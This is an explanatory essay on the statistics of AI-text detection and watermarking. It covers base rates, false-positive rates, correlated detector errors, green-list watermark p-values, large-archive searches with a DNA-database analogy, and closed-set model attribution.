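A detector is well calibrated if each score matches the percentage of documents with that score that AI wrote. To check this, a developer can collect all the test documents that scored about 98% and count how many AI wrote. If AI wrote about 98% of them, and the percentages also match at other scores, the detector is calibrated on that test set. Adam explains in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* that GPTZero adjusts its raw scores to bring them closer to this ideal, but that perfect calibration is nearly impossible.

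Even a perfectly calibrated detector is calibrated only for a particular mix of human and AI texts. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of each may not give correct probabilities in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common.

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half AI text and half human text. Among the test documents that score 98%, AI texts outnumber human ones by 49 to 1. Since the two kinds were equally common in the test set, an AI text is 49 times as likely as a human text to get this score, which is a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 49 to 99. An essay in that class that scores 98% therefore has a 33% chance of having been written by AI.

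In general, for a score q,

$$\text{odds in the class}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\text{prior odds in the class}}{\text{prior odds in the test set}}$$

If AI wrote 10% of the essays in the class, an essay with the same score has an 84% chance of being AI-written. If AI wrote 80%, the chance is 99.5%, so the displayed figure would be too low. The correction assumes that the class differs from the test set only in its proportion of AI essays. If its human essays also differ in kind from the human texts in the test set, the likelihood ratio of 49 is wrong too.

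GPTZero doesn't say what mix of human and AI writing it means by "similar documents". According to its guide for programmers, when the detector's confidence is high, it correctly classifies 99.1% of human articles and 98.4% of AI articles. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 articles with high-confidence results, the detector would correctly flag about 98 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 89 of the 9,900 human articles. A high-confidence AI result would then be right only slightly more than half the time.

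Schnell also notes that a posterior can be exactly 100% only if no human could have written the text. That is a very bold claim to make about ordinary prose, so a displayed "100%" is best read as rounded.

### One flag, different base rates

Many users ignore the percentage and ask only whether the detector flagged the essay. Schnell imagines a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, run on 10,000 essays. If AI wrote 1% of them, the detector catches about 95 of the 100 AI essays. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human essays, or about 495, so only 95 of the 590 flags (about 16%) are right. If AI wrote half the essays, the same detector would give 4,750 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so 95% of its flags would be right.

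The next table repeats the calculation with better detectors and an intermediate base rate, keeping the sensitivity at 95%. Each entry is the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay.

| Share of essays that AI wrote | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| *Answer under the prosecutor's fallacy* | *95%* | *99%* | *99.9%* |

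As with the archive, the fallacy gives about the right answer at a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 1%, it is off by 79 percentage points for the weakest detector and by 9 for the strongest. The relevant part of the table therefore depends on false-positive rates in practice and on the share of the population that uses AI.

### Error rates on texts of known origin

The simplest way to measure a false-positive rate is to test the detector on texts that people wrote before chatbots were widely available. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage, then ran everything through three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on a model called RoBERTa. With the threshold at 0.5, the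 results were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The commercial detectors all had false-positive rates below 1%, well under the 5% in Schnell's example. Pangram had no false positives on 1,992 passages, but its true rate could still be above zero. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many passages. The RoBERTa detector missed few AI passages because it flagged nearly everything.

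Jabarian and Imas also looked for the threshold that best separated human and AI texts in each genre. For Pangram it was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. The same raw score can therefore indicate AI writing in one genre and human writing in another. They recommend that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate it will accept, and then set the threshold to meet it. A cap limits the share of honest writers who are accused, but it does not determine the chance that an accusation is right. With a cap of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 95% and a base rate of 1%, about a third of the flags would be wrong.

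Mixed collections of public texts may differ from the essays an institution receives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) instead studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025, each with at least five essays. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so they assumed that applicants in the first three years had written without it and treated any flags from those years as false positives.

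| What counts as a match | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |

The false-positive rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Pangram's "AI" label was almost never wrong about an essay from before ChatGPT, but counting the "mixed" label as well flagged at least one essay from about one in eight applicants in 2022. The rates are also higher for applicants than for essays, because someone who submits five essays has five chances of a false positive. An admissions officer who quotes the rate for essays when accusing an applicant therefore understates the risk of a false positive.

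Unlike the much-cited 2023 study of detectors on English-test essays, this one found no sign that the false-positive rate was higher for international applicants. But its sample was limited to applicants to a single competitive program, all writing in English.

A detector can fail badly when people use it outside its reference population. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) ran five popular free detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh texts from before ChatGPT. TMR flagged 81.4% of the human passages. Fakespot flagged 25.5% overall and a third of the student reports and essays. Another detector flagged nothing, human or machine.

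If AI had written 5% of the texts, 93% of Fakespot's flags would have been on human-written texts. For TMR the figure was 97%, so only 3% of its flags would have been right. That is lower than the 5% chance that a randomly chosen text was AI-written, so a flag from TMR would have been weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Changing the thresholds did not help. When Ozaman set them to flag about 1% of human Kazakh texts, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the machine texts.

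In a fresh sample of 52 of its human passages, Ozaman judged only 33 to be valid, and some of the others read like machine translation. The invalid passages do not explain the result, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid ones. Ozaman did not test commercial detectors, and Turnitin returns no report for Kazakh papers. Ozaman's own Kazakh detector did much better, flagging 0.9% of human passages. If 5% of passages were AI-written, about 83% of its flags would be right, but that would fall to 62% if its false-positive rate were 2.7%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

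### When the shortcut is nearly right

A defender of detectors could reply that this arithmetic hardly matters for the best tools. In the table of base rates, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a source probability of at least 91% in every row, and some detectors now seem to have even lower false-positive rates. Pangram claims one mistake per 24,000 documents for its fourth version, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*. If such a detector had a sensitivity of 95%, 99.6% of its flags would be correct even if AI wrote only 1% of the texts.

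Tests by others support a very low false positive rate on ordinary prose. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI ones. The reply is therefore correct in many cases. When one of these detectors flags a long English essay as fully AI-generated, transposing the probabilities barely changes the conclusion.

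It can still change the number of people an institution wrongly accuses. Write f for the false-positive rate, s for the sensitivity and b for the base rate. When f is small enough, the share of flags that are wrong is approximately

$$f\times\frac{1-b}{s\,b}$$

The fallacy treats f, the false positive rate, as the share of flags that are wrong. With a sensitivity of 95%, this understates the true share by a factor of about nine at a base rate of 10%, and by a factor of about 100 at a base rate of 1%. For the detector that makes one mistake in 24,000 human documents, a base rate of 1% means that about one flag in 230 is wrong. The difference may not matter to a teacher with one flagged essay, but it should matter to a company that screens millions of documents.

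The other half of the reply is that AI writing is now so common that base rates are no longer low. The admissions data allow a check that needs neither the base rate nor the sensitivity. Let r be the share of all essays that the detector flags. The wrong flags make up f(1 − b) of all essays, so

$$P(\text{human}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{f(1-b)}{r}\le\frac{f}{r}$$

In 2025, GPTZero gave 29.4% of the essays its high-confidence "AI" label, compared with 0.3% in 2022. If honest applicants still wrote as they had in 2022, at most 0.3/29.4, or about 1%, of the 2025 flags were wrong. For applicants with at least one essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed", the same calculation gives a limit of 11.9/63.0, or about 19%. Any institution that has kept essays from before ChatGPT can calculate this limit. But some honest writers may since have picked up the style of chatbots. If a detector now flags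 them more often, the old rate is too low.

Even a single detector's false-positive rate varies with the type of text, but both versions of the reply assume that the published rate applies to the text in question. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.49% for poetry, about 25 times as high. It also warns that lists, manuals, templated writing and dense equations are more prone to false positives.

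A detector's false-positive rate also changes with the length of the text, in ways that are hard to predict. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculated that, under a simple statistical model, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on long texts could give 12.2% on texts a quarter as long. In its tests on real scores based on how predictable the words were, short texts instead had fewer false positives than intended. In Ozaman's study, a detector trained on Kazakh flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages at its default threshold, but 24.4% when given only the first 50 words of each.

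A stricter threshold can lower the false-positive rate, but the detector will miss more AI texts. *SnapJudge* (2026) measured this trade-off for detectors of AI-written mathematics. One detector caught 93.8% of proofs by leading models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but 67.8% at 0.001%. At the stricter setting, a flag would be stronger evidence that AI wrote a proof, although an unflagged proof would be more likely to be AI-written than at the looser setting.

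The calculations so far also assume that every text is either wholly human or wholly AI-written, but many are a mix. In a hypothetical class of 1,000, AI wrote 100 of the essays, 300 students wrote their own and had AI polish the language, and 600 used no AI. The detector flags 95% of the first group, 8% of the second and 0.1% of the third. The 8% is plausible, since one of Ozaman's detectors flagged 7.7% of AI-polished Kazakh passages. At these rates, the detector flags 95 AI-written essays, 24 polished ones and about 0.6 essays written without AI.

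Only 79% of the flagged essays are AI-written, compared with 99% in the table for the same base rate and false-positive rate. Nearly every flag is still correct if the rules forbid all AI use, but if they allow polishing, a fifth of the flags fall on students who followed the rules. The 0.1% false-positive rate is accurate under either rule, though it describes only students who used no AI.

Vendors have begun to publish separate error rates for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" labels. Pangram's *Introducing AI assistance detection* reports that the company's detector labels about 1 in 15,000 human essays "fully AI-generated" but 1 in 700 "lightly AI-assisted". Anyone who quotes the 1 in 15,000 rate to support an accusation based on a "lightly AI-assisted" label understates the match probability, the chance that a human essay gets that label, by a factor of more than 20.

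### A prior for one accused person

Someone judging a flagged essay needs a prior as well as the right false-positive rate, and no detector can supply that prior. One possible source is the share of papers that a detector flags across a whole population. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that Turnitin had flagged 3.3% of 65 million papers as mostly AI-written. But that share includes false positives. If Turnitin had flagged 1% of human papers at that level, up to 30% of the flags would have been wrong, and the base rate would have been lower than 3.3% unless the detector also missed many AI papers. The 2023 figure is also far out of date, as the admissions data show.

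Surveys can estimate the prior without circular reliance on the detector's own results, although people may not admit to breaking the rules. The prior also depends on what the writer is accused of. Isley and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help write their personal essays, and 20% of those had used it for a final draft. On those figures, the prior would be 30% for "used AI" but only 6% for "submitted an AI draft".

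Basing the prior on a narrower group may give a better estimate, but it can be unfair. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If these shares were used as priors, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 19 would mean a 98% chance of AI use for an international applicant and 92% for a domestic one. An office with a 95% cut-off would punish the international applicant and clear the domestic one on identical evidence about their essays, solely because of what other applicants did. With a better detector, whose flags had a likelihood ratio of 950, both probabilities would exceed 99.8%, and the choice of group would matter less.

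The prior also depends on why someone tested the essay. If a teacher runs the whole class through a detector, the class's base rate is a reasonable starting point. If the teacher tests a single essay because it sounds like a chatbot, the prior should be higher, but perhaps not by much. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays from a set of 100, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classified it as AI 67.8% of the time. On a balanced set, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, enough to raise a prior of 10% to about 19%. The same stilted phrasing may also have caused both the teacher's suspicion and the detector's flag, in which case the flag adds less evidence than its usual likelihood ratio implies.

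A disciplinary panel does not have to settle on an exact prior. It can instead work out how high the prior would need to be for the flag to meet its standard of proof. Suppose the panel wants to be 95% sure, which means posterior odds of 19 to 1. With a sensitivity of 95%, the prior would have to be at least:

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Prior needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
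| 5% | 19 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 2% |

The members may disagree about whether the prior is 5% or 30% and still agree that it is above 2%. With the weakest detector, they would have to believe before seeing the result that the student was as likely as not to have used AI.

If the prior is too low, the panel can look for evidence outside the finished text. Schnell suggests draft histories, notes made along the way, supervised writing, and asking the student to explain the argument or apply it to a new example. In a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, a flag from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate leaves a 49% probability that AI wrote the flagged essay. If the student also cannot explain the essay, and that is five times as likely for someone who submitted an AI essay as for someone who wrote their own, the probability rises to 83%. A nervous student may also do badly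 in such an interview, so the panel would need to estimate the interview's own false-positive rate, which is how often honest students fail it.

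## Agreeing detectors, watermarks and large searches

A disciplinary panel that doubts one detector may run a second. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays, the panel can multiply the rates to get a 1 in 10,000 chance that both flag an honest student's essay, but only if the detectors' errors are independent. The multiplication in *Collins* required the same assumption. Watermark tests produce even smaller numbers, which are just as easy to misread. A search of a large enough archive will turn up false matches however small the match probability is.

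### When detectors agree

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Those detectors are now out of date, but the results show how strongly errors can coincide. On average, a detector wrongly flagged 61.2% of the essays. For a given average, the product of seven rates is largest when all seven are equal. If the errors had been independent, the expected number of essays that all seven flagged would therefore have been at most

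$$91\times 0.612^7\approx 3$$

All seven detectors flagged 18 essays, or about 20% of the total. Even if the detectors had caught every AI-written essay, a unanimous verdict would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 5. Someone who multiplied the seven false positive rates would have calculated a ratio of 31 or more. With a prior of 10%, a ratio of 5 gives a 36% chance that AI wrote the essay, while a ratio of 31 gives 78%.

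The errors coincided because the detectors had much in common. Most of them were built on GPT-2, an early language model, and the essays that all seven flagged were unusually predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate of flags fell to 11.8%, and only one essay still triggered all seven detectors. When they had it simplify the words in essays by American eighth-graders, the average rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. A plain vocabulary could set off several detectors at once, so a second flag gave a teacher little new evidence.

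At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays, so a teacher who tried one detector after another until one flagged the essay would have accused 89 honest writers. The same practice does less damage with better tools, but it still raises the match probability. Seven detectors that each flag 1% of human essays can together flag up to 7%. The total is lower when the detectors' errors are correlated, because more of their false positives fall on the same essays. Anyone who reports only the detector that flagged an essay should still give the chance that at least one of the detectors tried would flag a human essay.

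Detectors that work in different ways can make nearly independent errors on human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested open Pangram, a free model trained on labelled examples, and Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The test used 1.77 million English-language web pages from before 2022, so almost every flag must have been a mistake. There were 5,278 pages that both detectors flagged, close to the 5,422 expected if they flagged pages independently.

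Binoculars made most of its mistakes on short pages, while open Pangram had its highest error rate on long ones. That difference lowers the correlation between their errors, which is near zero overall. Among pages of similar length, both detectors may misjudge the same page somewhat more often than the overall count suggests.

Agreement between detectors can also be weak evidence even when their errors are independent. The two detectors jointly flagged 58% of the AI texts in a benchmark called RAID and about 0.3% of the old pages, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 190. But the study's statistical model of the web pages implies that Binoculars did much worse on them than on the benchmark, flagging AI pages hardly more often than human ones. If so, its agreement with open Pangram added almost no evidence that a page was AI-written.

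On AI-written text, the detectors' results were clearly dependent. The study measured this with φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no results that is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always agree. Across the benchmarks and pairs of detectors, φ ranged from 0.18 to 0.56. On RAID, open Pangram and Binoculars each missed about 28% of the texts. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 220 of the same texts, but the published rates imply about 380. Two "human" verdicts are therefore weaker evidence of innocence than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

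A second detector from the same company may add even less evidence. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that open Pangram caught. The study left Pangram 4 out of its main calculation to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The two detectors shared no false positives in a sample of 15,376 human-written English pages. But only 0.2 shared false positives would be expected if they were independent, so the sample was too small to show whether their false positives are related.

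An institution that has essays from before ChatGPT can avoid the multiplication by running all the detectors on them and counting how often every detector flags the same essay.

### The green-list test

A watermark's developer can calculate a match probability without collecting any human texts. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme that works on tokens, the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text. Before the model picks each token, the program seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list". It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount. This makes a green token more likely where several tokens would fit, but makes little difference after "Barack", where "Obama" is almost certain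 to follow.

Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, even without access to the model. The null hypothesis is that whoever or whatever produced the text did so without knowledge of the rule. Of T tokens, γT should then be green on average. If G tokens are green, the test computes

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which is the excess of green tokens measured in standard deviations.

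Suppose a text has 400 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each token, and 240 of the tokens are green. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected count is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so z = 4. The p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high under that hypothesis, is about 3 in 100,000.

This is a match probability. Reading it as a 3-in-100,000 chance that a human wrote the text would be transposition, because it leaves out the base rate of marked texts. Text written "without knowledge of the rule" can also come from a model. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) states that the null hypothesis covers both human writing and text generated without the watermark, so a text with the expected number of green tokens could still have come from a different model.

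The test has an advantage over detectors. Its p-value comes from the random lists rather than a sample of human writers, so a limited vocabulary or an unusual first language should not by itself make a false match more likely. The reference population therefore matters much less than it did for the TOEFL essays.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues nevertheless transposed the probability when they illustrated their method. Their example is a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, 28 of which were green, when 9 would be expected without a watermark. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion and said they were "extremely certain that this text is machine generated". The transposition does little harm here, because even if only one text in a billion carried the watermark, a real match would still be more than 10,000 times as likely as a chance one.

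The probability, however, is too small. The z formula relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation this far into the tail when the text is so short. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 5 in 100 billion, nearly a thousand times as much. The difference is small in the 400-token example, where the exact answer is about 4 in 100,000 instead of 3. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses the binomial distribution for this test. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test's measured false-positive rate was consistently higher than its theoretical one.

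Repetition can cause a larger error. The green list after a given token is always the same, so a repeated pair of tokens gets the same result every time. Suppose a human text of 400 tokens repeats one pair 50 times. The pair's second token has a 50% chance of being green. If it is, the text needs only 190 green tokens from the other 350 to reach 240, which has a chance of about 6%. The overall chance of a false match is therefore about 3%, nearly a thousand times the nominal p-value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

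### Marked words in a human's text

Even an exact p-value accounts only for chance matches, and a watermark can end up in a person's work in other ways. A reviewer might quote several paragraphs from a chatbot, or someone might write an article in Polish and have a model translate it. A model trained on watermarked text may also learn to reproduce the watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites research on watermarks that a model can learn through distillation. People may also be able to forge a watermark.

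If c is the share of human-written texts that carry the mark for such reasons, the match probability for human texts is approximately

$$P(\text{match}\mid\text{human author})\approx p+c$$

When p is 3 in 100,000, c is probably larger. Suppose a watermarked model wrote 1,000 of 100,000 student essays and the test catches 98% of them, about the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured at z = 4 on texts of 200 tokens. If chance were the only source of false matches, there would be 980 correct matches and about 3 false ones, so the model would have written 99.7% of the matching essays. But if one in 200 of the other students wrote an essay in another language and had the model translate it, there would be up to 495 more matches, and the model would have written only 66% of the matching essays. A lower p-value would barely change that figure, because nearly all the false matches would come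 from translation.

As with AI-polished essays, those 495 matches are errors only if the accusation is that the student did not write the essay.

### Watermarks in use in 2026

Text watermarks became much more common in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content machine-detectable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting this requirement. Anthropic signed it and announced that Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026 would mark their text worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since added watermarks to text from many older models. Its detector is in private preview for regulators, news organisations, educational institutions and some others.

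Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words determine the random choice between suitable next words. Someone with the key can check whether a text's words fit those choices. If the words fit, Anthropic says one can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". Calculating that probability also requires a base rate, which can't be obtained from the key.

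Elsewhere, Anthropic is more careful and says that a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A light proofread may leave too few of Claude's own word choices to detect, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI signature if they use Claude to clean up or translate them.

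OpenAI followed on October 5, 2026 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI's watermark is called textGrain and goes first to ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Developers who use OpenAI's API can opt in.

A watermark match can be weaker evidence than the green-list example suggests. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. If the detector meets that target, a match has a likelihood ratio of 80, similar to a flag from an ordinary detector with the same false-positive rate. With a prior of 1%, a passage that matches has a 45% chance of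 being watermarked. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 17% of watermarked passages, and the likelihood ratio drops to 17.

### Testing for a watermark without the key

Researchers without the key sometimes test whether a model has a watermark at all, and a small p-value in these tests may also have a cause other than a watermark. Desyatirikov tried such tests on Claude in September 2026. The researcher asks the model to write a sentence that contains a particular number and then to choose one of four words, such as fruits. A watermark makes each choice depend on the tokens before it, so changing the number should change which word the model favours. The null hypothesis is that the number makes no difference.

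One version of the test rejected this hypothesis, with a p-value below 0.001, on a small model that had no watermark. Mentioning a digit in the instructions was enough to change the model's preferred fruit. A second version worked correctly on the small model but gave p-values of about 0.001 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that Fable was watermarked and, at the time, that Haiku was not. The result for Haiku was statistically significant, but a watermark probably didn't cause it.

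A published test had the opposite problem and found nothing in ten attempts on Fable. One possible reason is that some watermarks skip any sequence of tokens that has already appeared. If sequences in the user's prompt also count, asking a model to copy a number turns the watermark off where the test looks for it. Desyatirikov showed that this can happen on a model with a known watermark, but not that it happens in Claude.

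The final version gave a p-value of 0.0005 for Fable and 1.00 for two unmarked Claude models. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the number, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. The same test later rejected the null hypothesis in all five trials on another model with no watermark. The best evidence for a watermark came when Anthropic began marking the two comparison models. One of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. This before-and-after comparison is more persuasive than the p-value because the watermark changed while the test stayed the same.

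### A million documents

Suppose someone applies the green-list test to a million unmarked documents and reports every one with z above 4. The p-value at that threshold is about 3.2 in 100,000, so about 32 documents will exceed it by chance. If a reporter hears about only one of them, its p-value will look as impressive as if nobody had tested the others.

How much this matters depends on how many marked documents the archive contains. The next table assumes that the test catches 98% of them.

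| Marked documents in a million | True matches | Chance matches | Share of matches that are really marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| 100 | 98 | 32 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 31 | 99.7% |

A larger search does not by itself make a match less reliable. If 1% of the documents are marked, a search of ten million will produce ten times as many false matches as a search of one million, and ten times as many true ones. A match is least reliable when someone searches a large archive for one or a few marked documents.

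Raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5.6 lowers the p-value to about 1 in 100 million, so a search of a million unmarked documents would produce only 0.01 false matches on average. A 200-token text would then need 140 green tokens instead of 129. The marked texts of that length in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment averaged 159.5, so a typical one would still be detected. Texts that someone has edited heavily, or in which the model had little choice of words, would be missed more often.

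Testing each passage of a long document is also a large search. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 500 passages of 200 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1% per passage, a novel written by a human would produce about five matches, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A critic who quotes only the matching passages therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The critic can avoid this problem by testing the novel as a whole or by reporting how many of the 500 passages matched.

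False matches also tend to come in groups. If a thousand contracts share the same long clause, its green tokens count towards each contract's score. The average number of false matches stays at 32 per million, but one search may find none and another may find hundreds of similar documents. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that open Pangram's false positives clustered within websites, perhaps because the detector reacted to the sites' templates. Ten flagged pages from one website are therefore weaker evidence than ten from different websites.

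That study also shows how to use a large search without trusting each match. It sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and used the flags on pages before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors were wrong. After correcting for these errors, it estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The correction works for the total without identifying which flags are false.

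The same figures give less reason to trust a flag on an individual page. The researchers had set open Pangram's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. If it catches 72% of AI pages, as it did on RAID, and AI text is as common as the study estimates, about 89% of its flags on English-only pages would be right, but only about 39% of those on bilingual pages.

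### The dispute over DNA databases

When police have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect, they run a similar search, comparing the DNA with every profile in a database. Suppose that any of 10 million people could have left the DNA, that 1 million of them are in the database, and that one person in a million has the profile. The search finds exactly one match. Statisticians have disagreed about whether the search makes this match weaker or stronger evidence.

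In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that experts multiply the match probability by the number of profiles searched. Here the product is 1, meaning the search would find one match on average even if the real source were not in the database, so a match seems to show nothing. The same year, the statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that the search slightly strengthens the case, because it also rules out the other 999,999 people in the database.

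The formula 1/(1 + Np), which gave the probability that the Collinses were guilty, supports Balding and Donnelly. Suppose all 10 million people are equally likely to be the source before any testing. If the police had tested only this one man, they would expect about 10 other matches in the population, and the probability that he was the source would be 1/11, or 9%. After the search, only the 9 million people outside the database remain untested. About 9 of them should match, so the probability rises to 1/10, or 10%.

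The committee's multiplication leads to the same 10% when combined with the right prior. The multiplication applies to the hypothesis that the source is somewhere in the database, which has prior odds of 1 million to 9 million, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the committee's figure of 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Since only one person in the database matched, the probability that the source is in the database is now the probability that this man is the source.

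The two approaches conflict only when someone combines a probability from one with a prior from the other. Using the multiplied probability with this man's own prior of 1 in 10 million discounts the match twice for the size of the search, and makes him appear almost certainly innocent. Using the original one in a million with an even prior makes him appear almost certainly the source, even though only the search pointed to him.

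In practice, a match from a database search often makes a weaker case, because the police had no reason to suspect the man beforehand. Similarly, a watermark match deserves more confidence when the essay's author has admitted using Claude than when the match turned up in a scan of a million essays.

Someone who finds a watermark match in a scan can strengthen it by testing another text of similar length by the same author from the same project, if one exists. Rerunning the test on the same text adds no evidence because the result will be identical. Of 32 documents that matched by chance, only about 0.001 would be expected to pass a second, independent test at z = 4. The second text must not share repeated phrases or quotations with the first, since these could cause a false match in both.

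## Naming the model when the list of candidates is incomplete

A watermark test checks for one company's mark. An investigator can also compare an unmarked text's style with samples from several models and name the closest one, but that answer can be right only if the true source is among the models compared. The people who attributed Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek were choosing from the developers they had in mind, but the model came from Xiaomi.

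### How a closed-set classifier works

A closed-set classifier assigns every text to one of a fixed list of sources. Most earlier research on model attribution takes this form, as Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. To build one, a developer sends the same prompts to each model on the list, labels every answer with the model that wrote it, and trains a neural network on the labelled answers. For a given text, the network computes one score per model, $s_1$ to $s_N$. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

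$$q_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+\dots+e^{s_N}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to give the correct model a higher probability. Every training text comes from a model on the list, so the network is never trained on text from any other source.

The softmax also hides any sign that a text fits all the models badly. If five models get scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the first model's probability is 97%. Scores of −5, −10, −10, −10 and −10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

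A result of 97% is therefore conditional on the list being complete. To remove that condition, one has to multiply by the probability that the source is on the list at all:

$$P(\text{model}\mid\text{text})=P(\text{model}\mid\text{text, source listed})\times P(\text{source listed}\mid\text{text})$$

If an investigator who has read the text thinks there is a 60% chance that its source is on the list, the 97% falls to 58% (0.97 × 0.60). The classifier provides only the 97%, and even that figure depends on how common each model was in the training data. The missing source may also be a person, and a classifier trained only on chatbots' answers will attribute that person's essay to a chatbot.

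### Telling five chat models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

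They also trained classifiers on each pair of models. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the hardest pair to tell apart, but the classifier was still right 97.2% of the time. That figure depends on the prompts. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) found the same two models' answers surprisingly hard to distinguish on prompts from the OpenHermes collection.

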